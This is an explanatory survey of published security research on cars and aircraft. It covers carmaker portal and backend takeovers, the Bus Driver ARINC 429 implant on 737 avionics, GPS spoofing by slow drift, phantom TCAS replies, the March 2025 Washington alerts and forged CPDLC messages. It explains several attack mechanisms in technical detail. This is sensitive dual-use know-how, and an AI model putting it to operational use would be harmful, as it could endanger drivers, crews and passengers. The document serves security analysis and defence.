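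Eaton Zveare found a comparable weakness in a central portal for US dealers, run by a carmaker he has not named. Employees could join only by invitation. In *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US*, Zveare (2025) writes that he got in because the portal did not verify the invitation and its system for creating accounts did not check whether the user was allowed to create an administrator. He made himself a national administrator, with access to more than 1,000 dealerships. According to SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft*, he tested his access on a friend's car by transferring it to a new account, then tracking it, unlocking it and starting the engine through the ordinary app. He needed only the owner's name to find the car, and believes the method would have worked on any of the company's models since 2012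 with a standard telematics unit.

Zveare told TechCrunch, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars*, that such failures are "always related to authentication". That fits the unchecked invitation better than the missing check on administrators, which is an authorisation failure. A portal that verifies every invitation can still let a junior salesperson take control of the whole network if it doesn't check what each user is allowed to do.

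Even a portal without such errors gives many people power over other people's cars. Curry notes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California without setting off an alarm, because that is part of the job. An attacker who bribes or deceives that employee gets the same access without having to find a flaw in the portal.

### Two carmakers and a default password

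*Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) describes an attack that depended on several separate mistakes. Shah and Curry broke into the two carmakers' systems in early 2026. They had found ways to control cars from many other brands over the years, but never from these two. Both companies asked not to be named, and Shah and Curry agreed.

They began by taking apart the two companies' Android apps, which both logged customers in through ForgeRock, an identity platform that now belongs to Ping Identity. One part of the platform handles logins, and another, OpenIDM, stores the customer records. OpenIDM comes with an administrator console that has its own password. ForgeRock advises its customers to remove or protect this console before they put the software into service. The console was still on these servers, and it still used the default password printed in the documentation, according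 to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026).

A filter in front of the servers was meant to block requests for the console from the internet, but it interpreted web addresses differently from the server behind it. The researchers wrote an address that the filter treated as a request for a harmless file and the server treated as a request for the console. They then logged in with the default password.

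The console gave them access to a scheduler, a tool that runs small programs at set times, and they used it to run their own code on the server. The same filter protected the customer records, but it only examined traffic from outside, so it did not check requests from their code on the server. They changed the email address and password on a test account, logged in through the ordinary app and received the same access tokens the owner would have had. With the owner standing beside the car, they unlocked it, started the engine, stopped it and locked the car again. They could also see the car's location and other data.

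In this last stage the vehicle service worked as designed, because the token was valid. The owner would have had trouble noticing the intrusion, because changing the password did not end the existing session in the owner's app, and the researchers could divert the app's alerts to their own phone.

Shah and Curry say they could have created a session for any customer account on the affected servers. They tried this only on accounts and cars they owned or had permission to use, so the wider claim is an inference. It is a strong one, because anyone who can edit one customer record on such a server can edit the others. They reported the problem to both carmakers, which fixed it in about two hours and replaced the affected credentials.

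Shah published a second account on the same day in November 2026. The first describes work on US accounts and vehicles, which The Hacker News dates to February 2026. The second, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026), describes a different attack, on Australian systems, which he and Curry began in July. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) identifies the target as one of the same two carmakers. The two-hour repair was therefore in the US case. Shah gives no date for a repair in Australia.

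The Australian attack started from a number plate. State registration websites convert a plate into an identification number, which people buying a used car need to check its history. The carmaker had left an internal testing tool on the public internet. The code that this tool sent to every visitor's browser contained the keys to its functions, one of which converted an identification number into a customer's account details. The tool could not send commands to a car, but the researchers also found an administrator's login for the identity server in web code on the same domain. The carmaker had meant that login for a test system, but it worked on the live one. The second login step was misconfigured, so the researchers could then take over accounts and unlock cars.

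A filter protected this identity server too, and the researchers again got past it with an address that the filter and the server interpreted differently. Shah thinks that when a company invests heavily in such filters, it is usually covering up something it knows is weak. That is a guess about motives, but the timing supports a narrower criticism, that the carmaker's Australian servers were open to this kind of attack five months after another of its regions had suffered a similar one.

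The two attacks covered cars in Australia, the United States and Canada, fewer countries than the title of Shah's article suggests. Mascellino notes that neither account mentions any malicious use or whether anyone looked for it. In other cases, Kia concluded that nobody had exploited its flaws, Curry says the same of Subaru's, and the carmaker Zveare investigated found no sign of an earlier intruder. But commands sent from a valid account look much like ordinary use, and these companies had not known about the weaknesses, so their logs may not have recorded what an investigator would need.

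### How the reach compares with break-ins to single cars

These researchers did not have to work out any model's wiring or messages, because the carmaker's backend handles those differences for customers and would also do so for an intruder. One missing check on Kia's dealer site exposed a decade of models. Unlike a thief with the KARR key, someone with access to Subaru's administration account could have worked from another continent, taking about ten seconds per car.

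This kind of reach falls short of level 4. In every demonstration on a car, the researchers took over one chosen vehicle at a time. An attacker could have automated the process, and the Kia team built a tool that needed only a number plate. But nobody has shown that a carmaker's servers would pass on a hundred thousand unlock commands in an hour without slowing down or alerting someone. The Maryland scooter incident, which was accidental, came closest to a fleet-wide command.

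Backend repairs also reach the whole fleet, and owners didn't have to install anything in these cases, as owners of cars with the KARR device must. Reviver fixed its flaw within a day and Subaru in about 16 hours. Zveare reported his findings on 3 February 2025, and the carmaker fixed them within a week, according to CyberInsider's *Web portal flaws allowed hackers to remotely unlock cars across the U.S*. Kia took about two months to confirm a fix. A backend flaw is therefore among the easiest to remove once the company knows about it. Cars are at risk until then, and nobody outside the company can measure how long that period lasts.

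The effects on each car were milder than in the Jeep experiment. An intruder could track a car, unlock it, start its engine and sound its horn, and could use Spireon's devices to stop some vehicles from starting. None of these audits produced control of the brakes or steering. The researchers gained the same powers as the owner's app or the company's staff, and these did not include driving. The results stayed at levels 1 and 2 because of the functions the carmakers chose to offer, not because a security barrier stopped the researchers.

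That choice is changing. Vay's cars already take steering and braking commands from a remote desk, and companies that run driverless taxis send their vehicles instructions from central servers. If the app in the November 2026 case had included a command to drive, the researchers could have used it without finding another flaw, and a thief could have made the car drive to him. The two-hour repair was quick enough when the worst likely outcome was an unlocked door, but it would have been far too slow if an attacker had already been driving the cars.

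An on-board controller that prevents collisions would not block an order to pull over and stop, because that order is safe for one car. If 50,000 cars received it at the same moment, though, it could paralyse a city. No single car can detect that the others have received the same order. A limit on how many vehicles one account can command at once would stop such an attack, provided that the company enforces the limit on a system that the attacker can't enter with the same stolen login.

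## Tests of aircraft computers and onboard networks

Few security researchers can buy an airliner and spend a year taking it apart, as they can with a Jeep, so most public research on aircraft relies on second-hand parts, training simulators or software left exposed. Manufacturers and regulators have usually replied to the findings that a real aircraft would behave differently, and outsiders have rarely been able to check.

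### Four disputed claims

In *Aircraft Hacking* (2013), a talk at a conference in Amsterdam, security consultant and commercial pilot Hugo Teso described how an attacker might change an airliner's route by radio. His target was the flight management system, which stores the route and works out how to fly it. The attacker would use the position reports that aircraft broadcast to pick one, then contact it over ACARS, a text link between aircraft and ground stations that has no authentication. A specially written upload would exploit a programming error in the flight management system. Teso demonstrated this on virtual aircraft in a laboratory, with an Android app as the remote control, and said the laboratory used "real aircraft code and HW".

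The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that the technique "does not work on certified flight hardware". *FAA Dismisses Aircraft FMS Hacking Claim* (Bellamy, 2013) also quotes the agency as saying that the technique could not engage the autopilot or stop a pilot from overriding it. Bitdefender's *Security researcher hacks flight system to control a jet* reports that the European regulator pointed to major differences between PC training software and the software in an aircraft.

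Teso's own slides partly support the regulators. They list PowerPC as the processor in flight management systems and x86, the type found in PCs, as the one in the laboratory. Code written for one doesn't run on the other, so an attacker would at least have to rebuild the exploit. But the underlying error could still be in the real unit, and the FAA statement, as Bellamy quotes it, doesn't describe any test.

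Chris Roberts, the founder of the security company One World Labs, went further and claimed to have interfered with an aircraft in flight. In April 2015, he suggested on Twitter during a United Airlines flight that he could make the oxygen masks drop, and the FBI questioned him when he reached Syracuse. An agent's search warrant application, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes what he said in interviews earlier that year. Roberts said he had broken into entertainment systems 15 to 20 times by connecting his laptop to the electronics box under his seat. On one flight, he said, he overwrote code on the thrust management computer and sent one engine a climb command, which moved the plane sideways.

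United doubted that anyone could control an aircraft through its entertainment system, according to a news report hosted by Columbia University. After one flight, FBI agents found signs of tampering on the box under Roberts's seat, which supports his claim to have connected to the entertainment system but not his claim about the engine. Fox News' *FBI affidavit claims security expert admitted to briefly hacking flight controls* notes that he did not say when he had controlled the engine, so nobody can check his account against flight recorder data. Schneier, in *More on Chris Roberts and Avionics Security*, wrote as if Roberts had controlled the aircraft, but his source was the warrant application, which only records what Roberts said. Crow (2022), in *Security Testing Tools for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, sees no evidence that the attack succeeded, but thinks the design of modern aircraft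 makes a similar one possible.

The US Department of Homeland Security acquired a working Boeing 757, and in 2017 an official said publicly that a team had broken into it remotely the year before, while it was parked. The department withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the team reached the avionics or only some less important system. Crow, several of whose co-authors took part in the department's programme, says testing on a whole aircraft is extremely realistic, but the aircraft is expensive to buy, operate and maintain. Repairs are expensive too, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that changing one line of code across a fleet costs $1 million and takes a year.

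In August 2019, Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive presented an analysis of Boeing 787 code that Boeing had left unprotected. *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787* (Schneier, 2019) relays his main finding, a large number of memory errors in the system that handles maintenance and the pilots' electronic flight bag. That system is in the middle of an airliner's three network domains, between the passengers' screens and the flight controls. Santamarta claimed that an attacker could use the errors to gain a foothold there. Boeing answered that other barriers in the aircraft would stop the attack from going further.

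Both statements may be true, because Santamarta's finding is about how an attacker gets in and Boeing's answer is about how far the attacker can move afterwards. Testing Boeing's answer requires the 787's hardware. According to Crow, most of the plane's computing happens in two cabinets that run several applications on shared processors, and 21 smaller units pass data between the main network and devices on ARINC 429 or CAN. Boeing can reproduce all this in a laboratory, but an independent researcher can't afford the parts.

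### A warning about light aircraft

Small aircraft use CAN buses with the same weakness as those in cars. Rapid7's *New Research* (2019) examined these networks, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA based an alert on the work, *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics*. It warned that someone with physical access could attach a device to the bus and give the pilot false readings, such as a wrong altitude or airspeed. Such readings are more dangerous than the forged speedometer reading of 2010, because a pilot flying in cloud has little except the instruments to go by.

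CISA noted that carmakers had made progress in filtering messages and separating networks, and urged aircraft makers to evaluate the same measures. Flying's *DHS Issues Warning On Cybersecurity In Light Aircraft* advises owners to improve physical security and check that maintenance procedures keep strangers away from the avionics.

### Bus Driver

The best-documented experiment on airliner parts also starts from physical access. It tested ARINC 429, a data bus standard that allows only one transmitter on each bus, which specialists had regarded as an obstacle to forging messages. In *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus*, Wool and Gilboa Markevich (2020) wrote that an attacker could not simply add a second transmitter made from standard components. When they connected two transmitters to one bus, the voltage fell by half and the genuine messages failed. *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities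 and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Both works leave open the possibility that an attacker could use special hardware to disconnect or disable the genuine transmitter while the false one is sending.

Sam Crow and colleagues at UC San Diego and Oberlin College built a device that overpowers the genuine transmitter without disconnecting it, an attack they called Bus Driver. The device is about the size of a coin and costs less than $100 to build. Crow's thesis describes the early versions, and the team presented the finished work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

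The team attacked the link between the Boeing 737's flight management computer and its control display unit, the cockpit screen and keypad that pilots use to operate the computer. The computer plans the route, calculates take-off figures and guides the autopilot. One ARINC 429 bus carries text from the computer to the screen, and another carries button presses back.

The bench used genuine parts, including a flight management computer that had flown on a Southwest Airlines 737 and a display unit from the Indonesian carrier Batavia Air. A third unit held a relay that can switch the computer's input from the captain's keypad to a maintenance connector. The researchers simulated the other systems that these units need to run. The computer and display unit date from an older generation of the 737, but Crow writes that some Next Generation aircraft still fly with them and that they are interchangeable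 with the newer models.

### Why the stronger transmitter wins

An ARINC 429 bus is a pair of wires. To send a 1, the transmitter puts +5 volts on one wire and −5 volts on the other, a difference of +10 volts. To send a 0, it reverses the voltages, and between bits it returns both wires to zero. Inside the transmitter, each wire passes through a 37.5-ohm resistor, for a total of 75 ohms. The standard requires these resistors to match the transmitter's impedance to the cable's.

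Suppose that the genuine transmitter applies a voltage *V*₁ through a resistance *R*₁, and a second device on the same wires applies *V*₂ through *R*₂. The two resistances then form a voltage divider. If we ignore the small current that the receivers draw, the voltage on the bus is

*V* = (*V*₁ × *R*₂ + *V*₂ × *R*₁) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂).

Each device's voltage is multiplied by the other device's resistance, so the device with the lower resistance has more influence. The table compares a second ordinary transmitter, at 75 ohms, with an implant assumed to have a resistance of 1 ohm.

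| Genuine transmitter | Second device | Bus voltage, second device at 75 ohms | Bus voltage, second device at 1 ohm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 V (a 1) | 0 V (silent or blocking) | +5 V | +0.13 V |
| +10 V (a 1) | −10 V (a 0) | 0 V | −9.74 V |
| −10 V (a 0) | +10 V (a 1) | 0 V | +9.74 V |

Two ordinary transmitters have equal influence, so the bus settles at the average of their voltages. This explains the halved signal that Wool and Gilboa Markevich saw. Bus Driver sends its messages through powerful amplifiers without the resistors. In the second row, the genuine transmitter is sending a 1, but the bus is at −9.74 volts. The standard allows a transmitter to send a 0 at anywhere from −9 to −11 volts, so every receiver reads a 0.

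The resistors also keep the genuine transmitter from burning out. When the implant holds the bus at zero against a 10-volt signal, the current is 10 / 75, or about 0.13 amps. Crow gives a practical figure of up to about 0.1 amps, which the transmitter can tolerate. The current's direction depends on the bit that the transmitter is sending, so the implant can measure that direction to read a message while preventing every other receiver from reading it.

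Crow tried the same approach on MIL-STD-1553, a bus common in military aircraft, with only partial success. Transformers separate each device from the bus's shared wires, so the implant needed two connections. Even then, it reduced the signal only from 9.7 volts to 3.0, and receivers can read anything above 0.6 volts. ARINC 429 is easier to overpower because its devices connect directly to the wires.

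### What the pilots would see

The attacker would plug the implant into an unused maintenance connector in the electronics bay under the aircraft's nose. People on the ground can reach the bay through a hatch. *Hardware implant exposes new risk in aircraft electronics* (Patringenaru, 2026) says the hatch is not locked. *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the research paper allows 15 seconds to open the hatch, 30 to fit the implant and 15 to close up. The connector powers the implant, and the connector's ordinary dust cap hides it.

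The implant could block the flight computer's text and show a page of its own, but the screen would then stop responding to the keypad and the pilots would immediately suspect a fault. Changing only a few characters on a genuine page is harder to notice, but it takes precise timing, because a message that arrives too early or too late makes the display return to its menu. The most capable version stores a full page from the flight computer, edits the copy and sends that to the screen, so the pilots can keep using the keypad while reading altered text.

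When the relay is switched, the implant can also imitate the keypad. It freezes the captain's screen while it enters a new waypoint or altitude and returns the computer to the page it was on, so the captain would see nothing change.

The first officer's display unit works independently of the captain's, so the altered route should be visible there. Other cockpit displays also continue to show correct data. If the crew noticed the change, they could disengage the autopilot and fly by hand. Guthrie (2026), in *Researchers Hack An Airline Analog*, notes that the 737's pilots move its control surfaces through cables, and Crow says a capable pilot can fly the aircraft safely with both units switched off.

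Manual control is less help against false take-off data than against a false course in cruise, because the crew has less time to discover the error. Kaspersky's *How to hack a Boeing 737 in 60 seconds for just $100* explains that the implant can alter the recorded weight of the aircraft without fuel, which affects the take-off speeds, and the assumed temperature that pilots use to choose the engine thrust. A crew with too little thrust may not discover it until they are near the end of the runway.

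The prototype has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so it might accept commands in flight. Crow suggests sending them over the aircraft's passenger Wi-Fi, and Gizmodo's *Researchers Built a Coin-Sized Device That Can Hack a Boeing 737's Electronics* reports that this could in theory let someone control the device from the internet. The team demonstrated the attack on a bench, not over the Wi-Fi of an aircraft in flight. If the link worked, Bus Driver would combine physical and remote access, as attacks through insurance dongles do. It would count as interference with motion, level 3 on the scale used for cars, because the autopilot can follow the altered route. An attacker would still need to fit a device to each aircraft targeted.

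### Boeing's response

The researchers told Boeing about the weakness in April 2020, briefed the company several times and later repeated the attack in a Boeing laboratory. Boeing thanked them and added members of the team to its security hall of fame. It told Information Age that the research "does not impose a threat to ongoing operational safety" (*Coin-sized device could hack Boeing airplanes*). It told WIRED that protections in the aircraft's design and its operating environment significantly limited the feasibility and risk of a real attack.

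These statements concern how likely an attacker is to reach the connector and how much harm would follow, and don't dispute that the device can overpower the bus. Boeing's case on access depends partly on airport security, because the hatch has no lock and ground staff routinely work near it. The researchers accept that someone who could get that close could plant a bomb instead, but they say an implant would suit an attacker with other aims, such as a government that wants to divert a flight and detain a passenger, or someone who wants an accident to look like the pilot's fault.

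Gizmodo reports that the researchers don't know whether Boeing has changed anything. Kaspersky writes that Boeing worked on the issue, but that nobody outside the company knows what measures it took, if any. The cheapest remedy the team proposed is to fill the connector with epoxy resin or remove it. Authentication would protect against more attacks but is much harder to add. An ARINC 429 message has room for only 19 bits of data, which Wool and Gilboa Markevich consider too few for a secure authentication code.

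### What a bench leaves out

A flight management computer tested on a bench isn't connected to the rest of a 737. *Triton*, by Crow, Farinholt and colleagues, describes the test system used for this kind of work, which combines real units with emulated and simulated ones. Some of the real units won't start unless they detect other equipment on the bus, so the researchers had to imitate that equipment. An imitation that lets a computer start may still respond to false data differently from the real unit, which might reject the data and raise an alarm. The real unit might also contain a flaw that the imitation lacks, and Crow argues that most simulations make systems look safer than they are.

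A bench test also has no crew, so it can't measure whether pilots would notice a shifted waypoint, which depends on their workload, their habits and what they cross-check. Only part of the one-minute installation time was measured. Crow reports timing people as they opened the hatch, but believes from experience that fitting the device takes 30 seconds.

Researchers' choice of aircraft depends on which used parts they can buy. Kirill Levchenko, a member of the Triton team, told USENIX (2019) that dealers and eBay sell components from dismantled 737s, while parts for the Boeing 777 and later aircraft are harder to find. Researchers therefore know most about older designs. The public evidence on the 787, which has far more two-way networking, is an analysis of code.

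No public test has shown anyone taking remote control of an airliner's flight controls. The 757 test can't settle the question while its details remain secret. GAO said only that there were no reports of successful attacks on avionics. Smithsonian Magazine states that no hacker has ever penetrated an airliner's flight control computers or any part of its avionics, but nobody is in a position to know that.

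Teso proposed breaking in by radio but demonstrated it only on virtual aircraft. Crow's team controlled a real flight computer, but had to plug something into it. Altering the route in a certified flight management computer by radio alone would combine the two results. The attacker would then control the autopilot's route, which the pilots could override, but not the flight controls themselves.

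## False signals sent to aircraft, ships and drones

Teso's attack needed a radio and a programming error in the flight computer, but an attacker who only wants to misdirect a machine doesn't need the error. Aircraft, ships and drones use radio signals to work out their own positions and those of their neighbours, and most civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. The receiver and the autopilot connected to it then work correctly, but on bad data. Jamming is a cruder attack that drowns the real signal in noise. The crew loses a reading and usually gets a warning, whereas spoofing gives them a wrong reading that looks normal.

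### Shifting a satellite position

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a microsecond, so each delay gives a distance, and four distances are enough to calculate the receiver's three coordinates and the error in its clock. The signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. The format of the civilian GPS signal is public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone build a transmitter that imitates the satellites.

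A careful attacker starts by copying each satellite's signal and timing the copy to reach the target's antenna in step with the real one. This requires knowing fairly precisely where the target is. At this stage the receiver still computes the right position. The attacker then raises the power until the copies are stronger than the originals and the receiver tracks them instead. Finally, the attacker gradually shifts the timing of the copies, and the computed position moves with them. If the attacker skips the matching stage, the receiver usually loses its lock or its computed position jumps, and a crew or a program may notice either.

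Suppose a ship is heading north on autopilot at 10 metres per second, and the attacker makes its computed position drift east by half a metre every second. The autopilot steers slightly west to cancel the apparent error.

| Time | False shift | Position on the display | Real position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 m east | On course | 30 m west of course |
| 10 minutes | 300 m east | On course | 300 m west of course |
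| 20 minutes | 600 m east | On course | 600 m west of course |

The ship's direction of travel changes by less than three degrees. The attacker can produce the full 600-metre shift without changing the timing of any one signal by more than about two microseconds.

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin did this outdoors. In 2012 they sent false signals to a small helicopter drone hovering over a test range in New Mexico. The drone's computed altitude rose, so it descended, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from crashing. In 2013 they misdirected a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, using equipment they had brought on board with the owner's consent. The crew corrected for a drift that had not happened and so steered the yacht off course. Both results are level 3 on the scale of outcomes, although the attackers did not tamper with the machines' software.

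These trials make Iran's account of how it captured a US RQ-170 surveillance drone more plausible, but they don't confirm it. Iran displayed the drone, almost undamaged, in December 2011. An Iranian engineer, speaking anonymously to the press, said that specialists had jammed its control link and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. Military receivers can use an encrypted GPS signal that an outsider can't imitate, so the Iranian account also requires that the drone had switched to the civilian signal. Without the drone's flight data, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

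Airliners now encounter false signals on routine flights. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) lists the Baltic region, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia as places where attacks on satellite navigation are increasing. A 2022 incident near Dallas, which GAO attributes to spoofing, delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance.

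The number of aircraft affected in the United States is hard to establish because the FAA does not monitor the signals continuously. Its officials told GAO that they lacked the tools to detect some kinds of interference and spoofing as they happen, mainly because of a lack of funding, so the agency investigates only after someone reports a problem. Any count based on reports will miss aircraft whose crews noticed nothing, including those targeted by careful attackers who managed to avoid detection.

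### Forged position broadcasts

Airliners also regularly broadcast their identity, altitude, speed and satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B, and anyone can receive the messages. The messages are unencrypted and unsigned, and their error check is no better at stopping forgeries than a CAN checksum, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can announce an aircraft that does not exist. An attacker can also spoof a real aircraft's GPS receiver. The aircraft will then broadcast the wrong position even though its ADS-B equipment is working correctly.

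Ground stations can test such a broadcast by comparing the exact times at which several receivers picked it up, which shows roughly where the transmitter is. A message that reports an aircraft at 10,000 feet but came from a car park will fail this test. Controllers can also look for the aircraft on radar, but a crew in the air has fewer ways to check.

### Phantom aircraft on the collision-avoidance display

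The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, does not rely on what other aircraft say about their distance. It sends out a radio query, the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically, and it measures the time in between. An older transponder, of the type known as Mode C, waits 3 microseconds before it replies with its altitude. If *T* is the total time in microseconds and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, the distance is

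*d* = ½ × *c* × (*T* − 3).

A reply after 23 microseconds puts the other aircraft 3,000 metres away. TCAS cannot verify that the transponder waited before replying. A forger can easily reply late, but that only makes the forger seem further away, which is useless for causing alarm. To seem closer, the forger must reply early, and each microsecond reduces the apparent distance by about 150 metres.

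TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory draws the pilots' attention to another aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend, and they must obey it at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else. An attacker who can trigger a resolution advisory can therefore make the pilots climb or descend without having access to the autopilot.

In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues showed in a laboratory that false radio signals could make a phantom aircraft appear to TCAS, the collision avoidance system used on aircraft. They imitated a modern transponder, which waits 128 microseconds before replying to TCAS. That is long enough for a fast computer with a software-defined radio to prepare a convincing reply. Their system kept up the exchange with TCAS, controlled the phantom's altitude and distance, and set off alerts. The equipment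 cost about $10,000.

On 21 January 2025, CISA published an advisory on the subject. According to OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, it described one flaw that could put fake aircraft on the display and another that could disable resolution advisories. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the advisory offered no mitigation for the forged signals and judged an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. Less than six weeks later, pilots approaching Washington National Airport began to receive alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see.

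### Washington, 1 March 2025

The alerts lasted three hours that morning. Longo and colleagues reconstructed them from recordings of radio conversations and from public ADS-B data, which include the description of the threat that an aircraft broadcasts when it receives a resolution advisory. They identified ten affected aircraft. Eight received resolution advisories, all to descend, and three of these broke off their landings. The median distance to the intruder in the 110 recorded messages was 370 metres, and 106 of the messages gave its altitude as exactly 2,300 feet. The pilots saw no intruder, although visibility was at least three nautical miles, and none appeared on the controllers' radar.

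A fault in the aircraft is very unlikely, because they came from two manufacturers and were built between 2004 and 2021. The researchers drew a circle around each aircraft, using its reported distance to the intruder as the radius. The circles would have crossed at one point if the intruder had been stationary and the distances true, but they didn't. Either something unseen flew alongside one airliner after another at a constant altitude, or a transmitter on the ground falsified its distance. Longo and colleagues think the second explanation is far more likely.

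They tested whether a transmitter could do this by imitating an old Mode C transponder, since the aircraft had all classified the intruder as one. Replying 3 microseconds early makes the transmitter appear about 500 metres closer than it is. The most aggressive method makes it appear more than 3.5 kilometres closer but puts two phantoms on the display, which does not match the events at Washington. An intermediate method produces a single phantom and could in theory reach almost 2.4 kilometres. An ordinary software-defined radio was too slow for this method, so they used a programmable chip on a board costing about $25,000 and achieved 1.9 kilometres. They ran the test inside a shielded enclosure, because the law forbids such transmissions in the open, and without the amplifier that a real attacker would need. The test shows that the timing is achievable, but not that anyone did this at Washington.

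To locate the transmitter, the researchers scattered 1,000 candidate positions over a map. Each alert carried a rough direction and a distance. The program raised or lowered each candidate's weight according to how well it fitted the alerts, and repeatedly replaced low-weight candidates with new ones near high-weight candidates. In simulations matched to the incident, the estimate was typically 855 metres from the true position. When the simulated transmitter was moving, which breaks one of the method's assumptions, the area of uncertainty grew about thirtyfold, a useful warning that the assumption doesn't hold.

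For the real data, the best estimate of the transmitter's position was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the restricted airspace around the vice president's residence. The paper gives P-56B a likelihood of 94.1% relative to a circle of the same size around the best estimate. This means that P-56B fits the data nearly as well as that circle, not that the transmitter was there with 94.1% probability. The paper also reports that two encounters were enough to narrow the search to 4.3 square kilometres, but only at 33% confidence, so a search team should have expected to find the transmitter outside that area about two times in three. About a third of the reported directions were outliers, which the program tried to remove before it started.

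The paper's abstract calls this evidence that an attack on TCAS in flight "has already occurred". Fortune (2025), however, reports that Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing on 27 March 2025 that the Secret Service and the Navy had set off the alerts while testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to that of TCAS, and that the FAA had warned them against it. Shepardson's *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* attributes the same explanation to the FAA. The Secret Service denied carrying out any such testing on the day of the alerts, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

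The most detailed official account is a letter of 14 April from Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025), two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives. They write that the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to Secret Service anti-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits without giving notice. Larsen and Thompson count ten resolution advisories during the first week of March, including those on Coast Guard aircraft, which may be why their total differs from the eight aircraft in the recordings.

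In their letter, Larsen and Thompson ask whether the "activation" was a test or a response to a suspected drone. If it was a response, the Secret Service's denial of testing and the FAA's finding could both be right. The spectrum analysis is not public. Larsen and Thompson relied on a briefing, so this evidence is second-hand, though it comes from people with access to the agency that made the measurements.

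Both accounts point to a transmitter on the ground near restricted airspace. Longo and colleagues suggest that an anti-drone system might create phantom aircraft to keep intruders away. They also write that a hostile state could have put a transmitter there to cast suspicion on the government, but they offer no evidence that one did. The government's equipment is the better-supported explanation for the source, but how it produced the phantom remains unclear. Stray noise from a badly filtered transmitter would not readily give the same altitude in 106 of 110 messages, which looks more like a fixed setting. To settle this, the Secret Service would have to say what the equipment was, which is the first question in the letter.

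Whatever the intention, the incident shows that a transmitter outside a laboratory can make airliners change course. It happened a month after a collision near the same airport killed 67 people, so crews had good reason to take a warning seriously.

### Forged messages from controllers

Controllers increasingly send instructions as text, through Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC). It carries changes of altitude, heading and radio frequency, which relieves crowded voice channels. Crews depend on it over oceans, where voice contact is poor. Smailes, Moser and colleagues pointed out in *You talkin' to me?* that neither voice nor text has any built-in security. But a pilot who hears a strange voice may become suspicious, and *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) argues that attacks are much harder to detect without that clue.

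The most complete demonstration, from August 2026, is *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs* (Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues, 2026). It describes software that makes a radio behave like a CPDLC ground station. The researchers tested it on certifiable hardware from Universal Avionics, in an environment they had developed with avionics makers and air traffic service providers. Their false station could hijack the link between a controller and a crew and send its own instructions, or shut down the service for every aircraft in radio range. The researchers say the system had been protected mainly by its complexity and obscurity, which no longer help once somebody has written the software.

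GAO warned in September 2026 that the same class of weakness could let an attacker cancel a flight's clearance with a forged message. That would cause a delay. A false altitude instruction could be far worse, but only if the crew acted on it, because CPDLC gives instructions to a pilot, who has to read, acknowledge and carry them out. Ziazi and colleagues consider the danger greatest when pilots are busy or communications are already poor. As with Bus Driver, tests on the equipment alone can't show how often crews would be deceived.

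CISA (2026) issued an advisory on the European-style version of the system, ATN-B1, on 7 August. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2025-71409* (2026) rates the missing authentication as a high-severity flaw. According to CISA's summary, reproduced in viry.cz's *CVE-2025-71409*, the flaws do not make an aircraft unsafe but can reduce safety margins by adding to workload and delaying urgent instructions. CISA judged exploitation outside a laboratory unlikely, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-71412* (2026). It had made a similar judgment about TCAS shortly before the Washington alerts. The equipment at Washington probably belonged to the government, so those alerts don't make the new assessment wrong. But the assessment is a judgment about the attackers CISA expects, not a measured property of the radio link.

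### What crews and other sensors can catch

A crew that doubts a text message can ask the controller by voice. AIN's *Honeywell Debunks Reports of Bogus CPDLC Messages* (2017) describes a case in which the pilots of a Gulfstream G550 saw the message "DESCEND AT MAXIMUM" and called air traffic control, which had not sent it. Honeywell, which made the flight management system, later said that the text was an outgoing message from the aircraft's own computer and that no spoofing had occurred. The check worked even though the pilots did not know what had caused the message. But they called because the wording was odd. An attacker would choose something routine, such as a small change of altitude, and might choose a place where a voice call takes a long time to get through.

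A crew can check GPS against the aircraft's inertial system, which calculates position from accelerations and turns without using any outside signal. If the GPS position suddenly jumps 50 kilometres, the two positions no longer match and the crew can discard the GPS one. A slow attack is harder to catch. A typical airliner's inertial system drifts by up to about one nautical mile an hour, or roughly half a metre per second, which is as fast as the false shift in the ship example above. An alarm sensitive enough to catch that shift at once would also go off on ordinary flights. Many aircraft also use GPS to correct the inertial system's drift, so a patient attacker can corrupt both.

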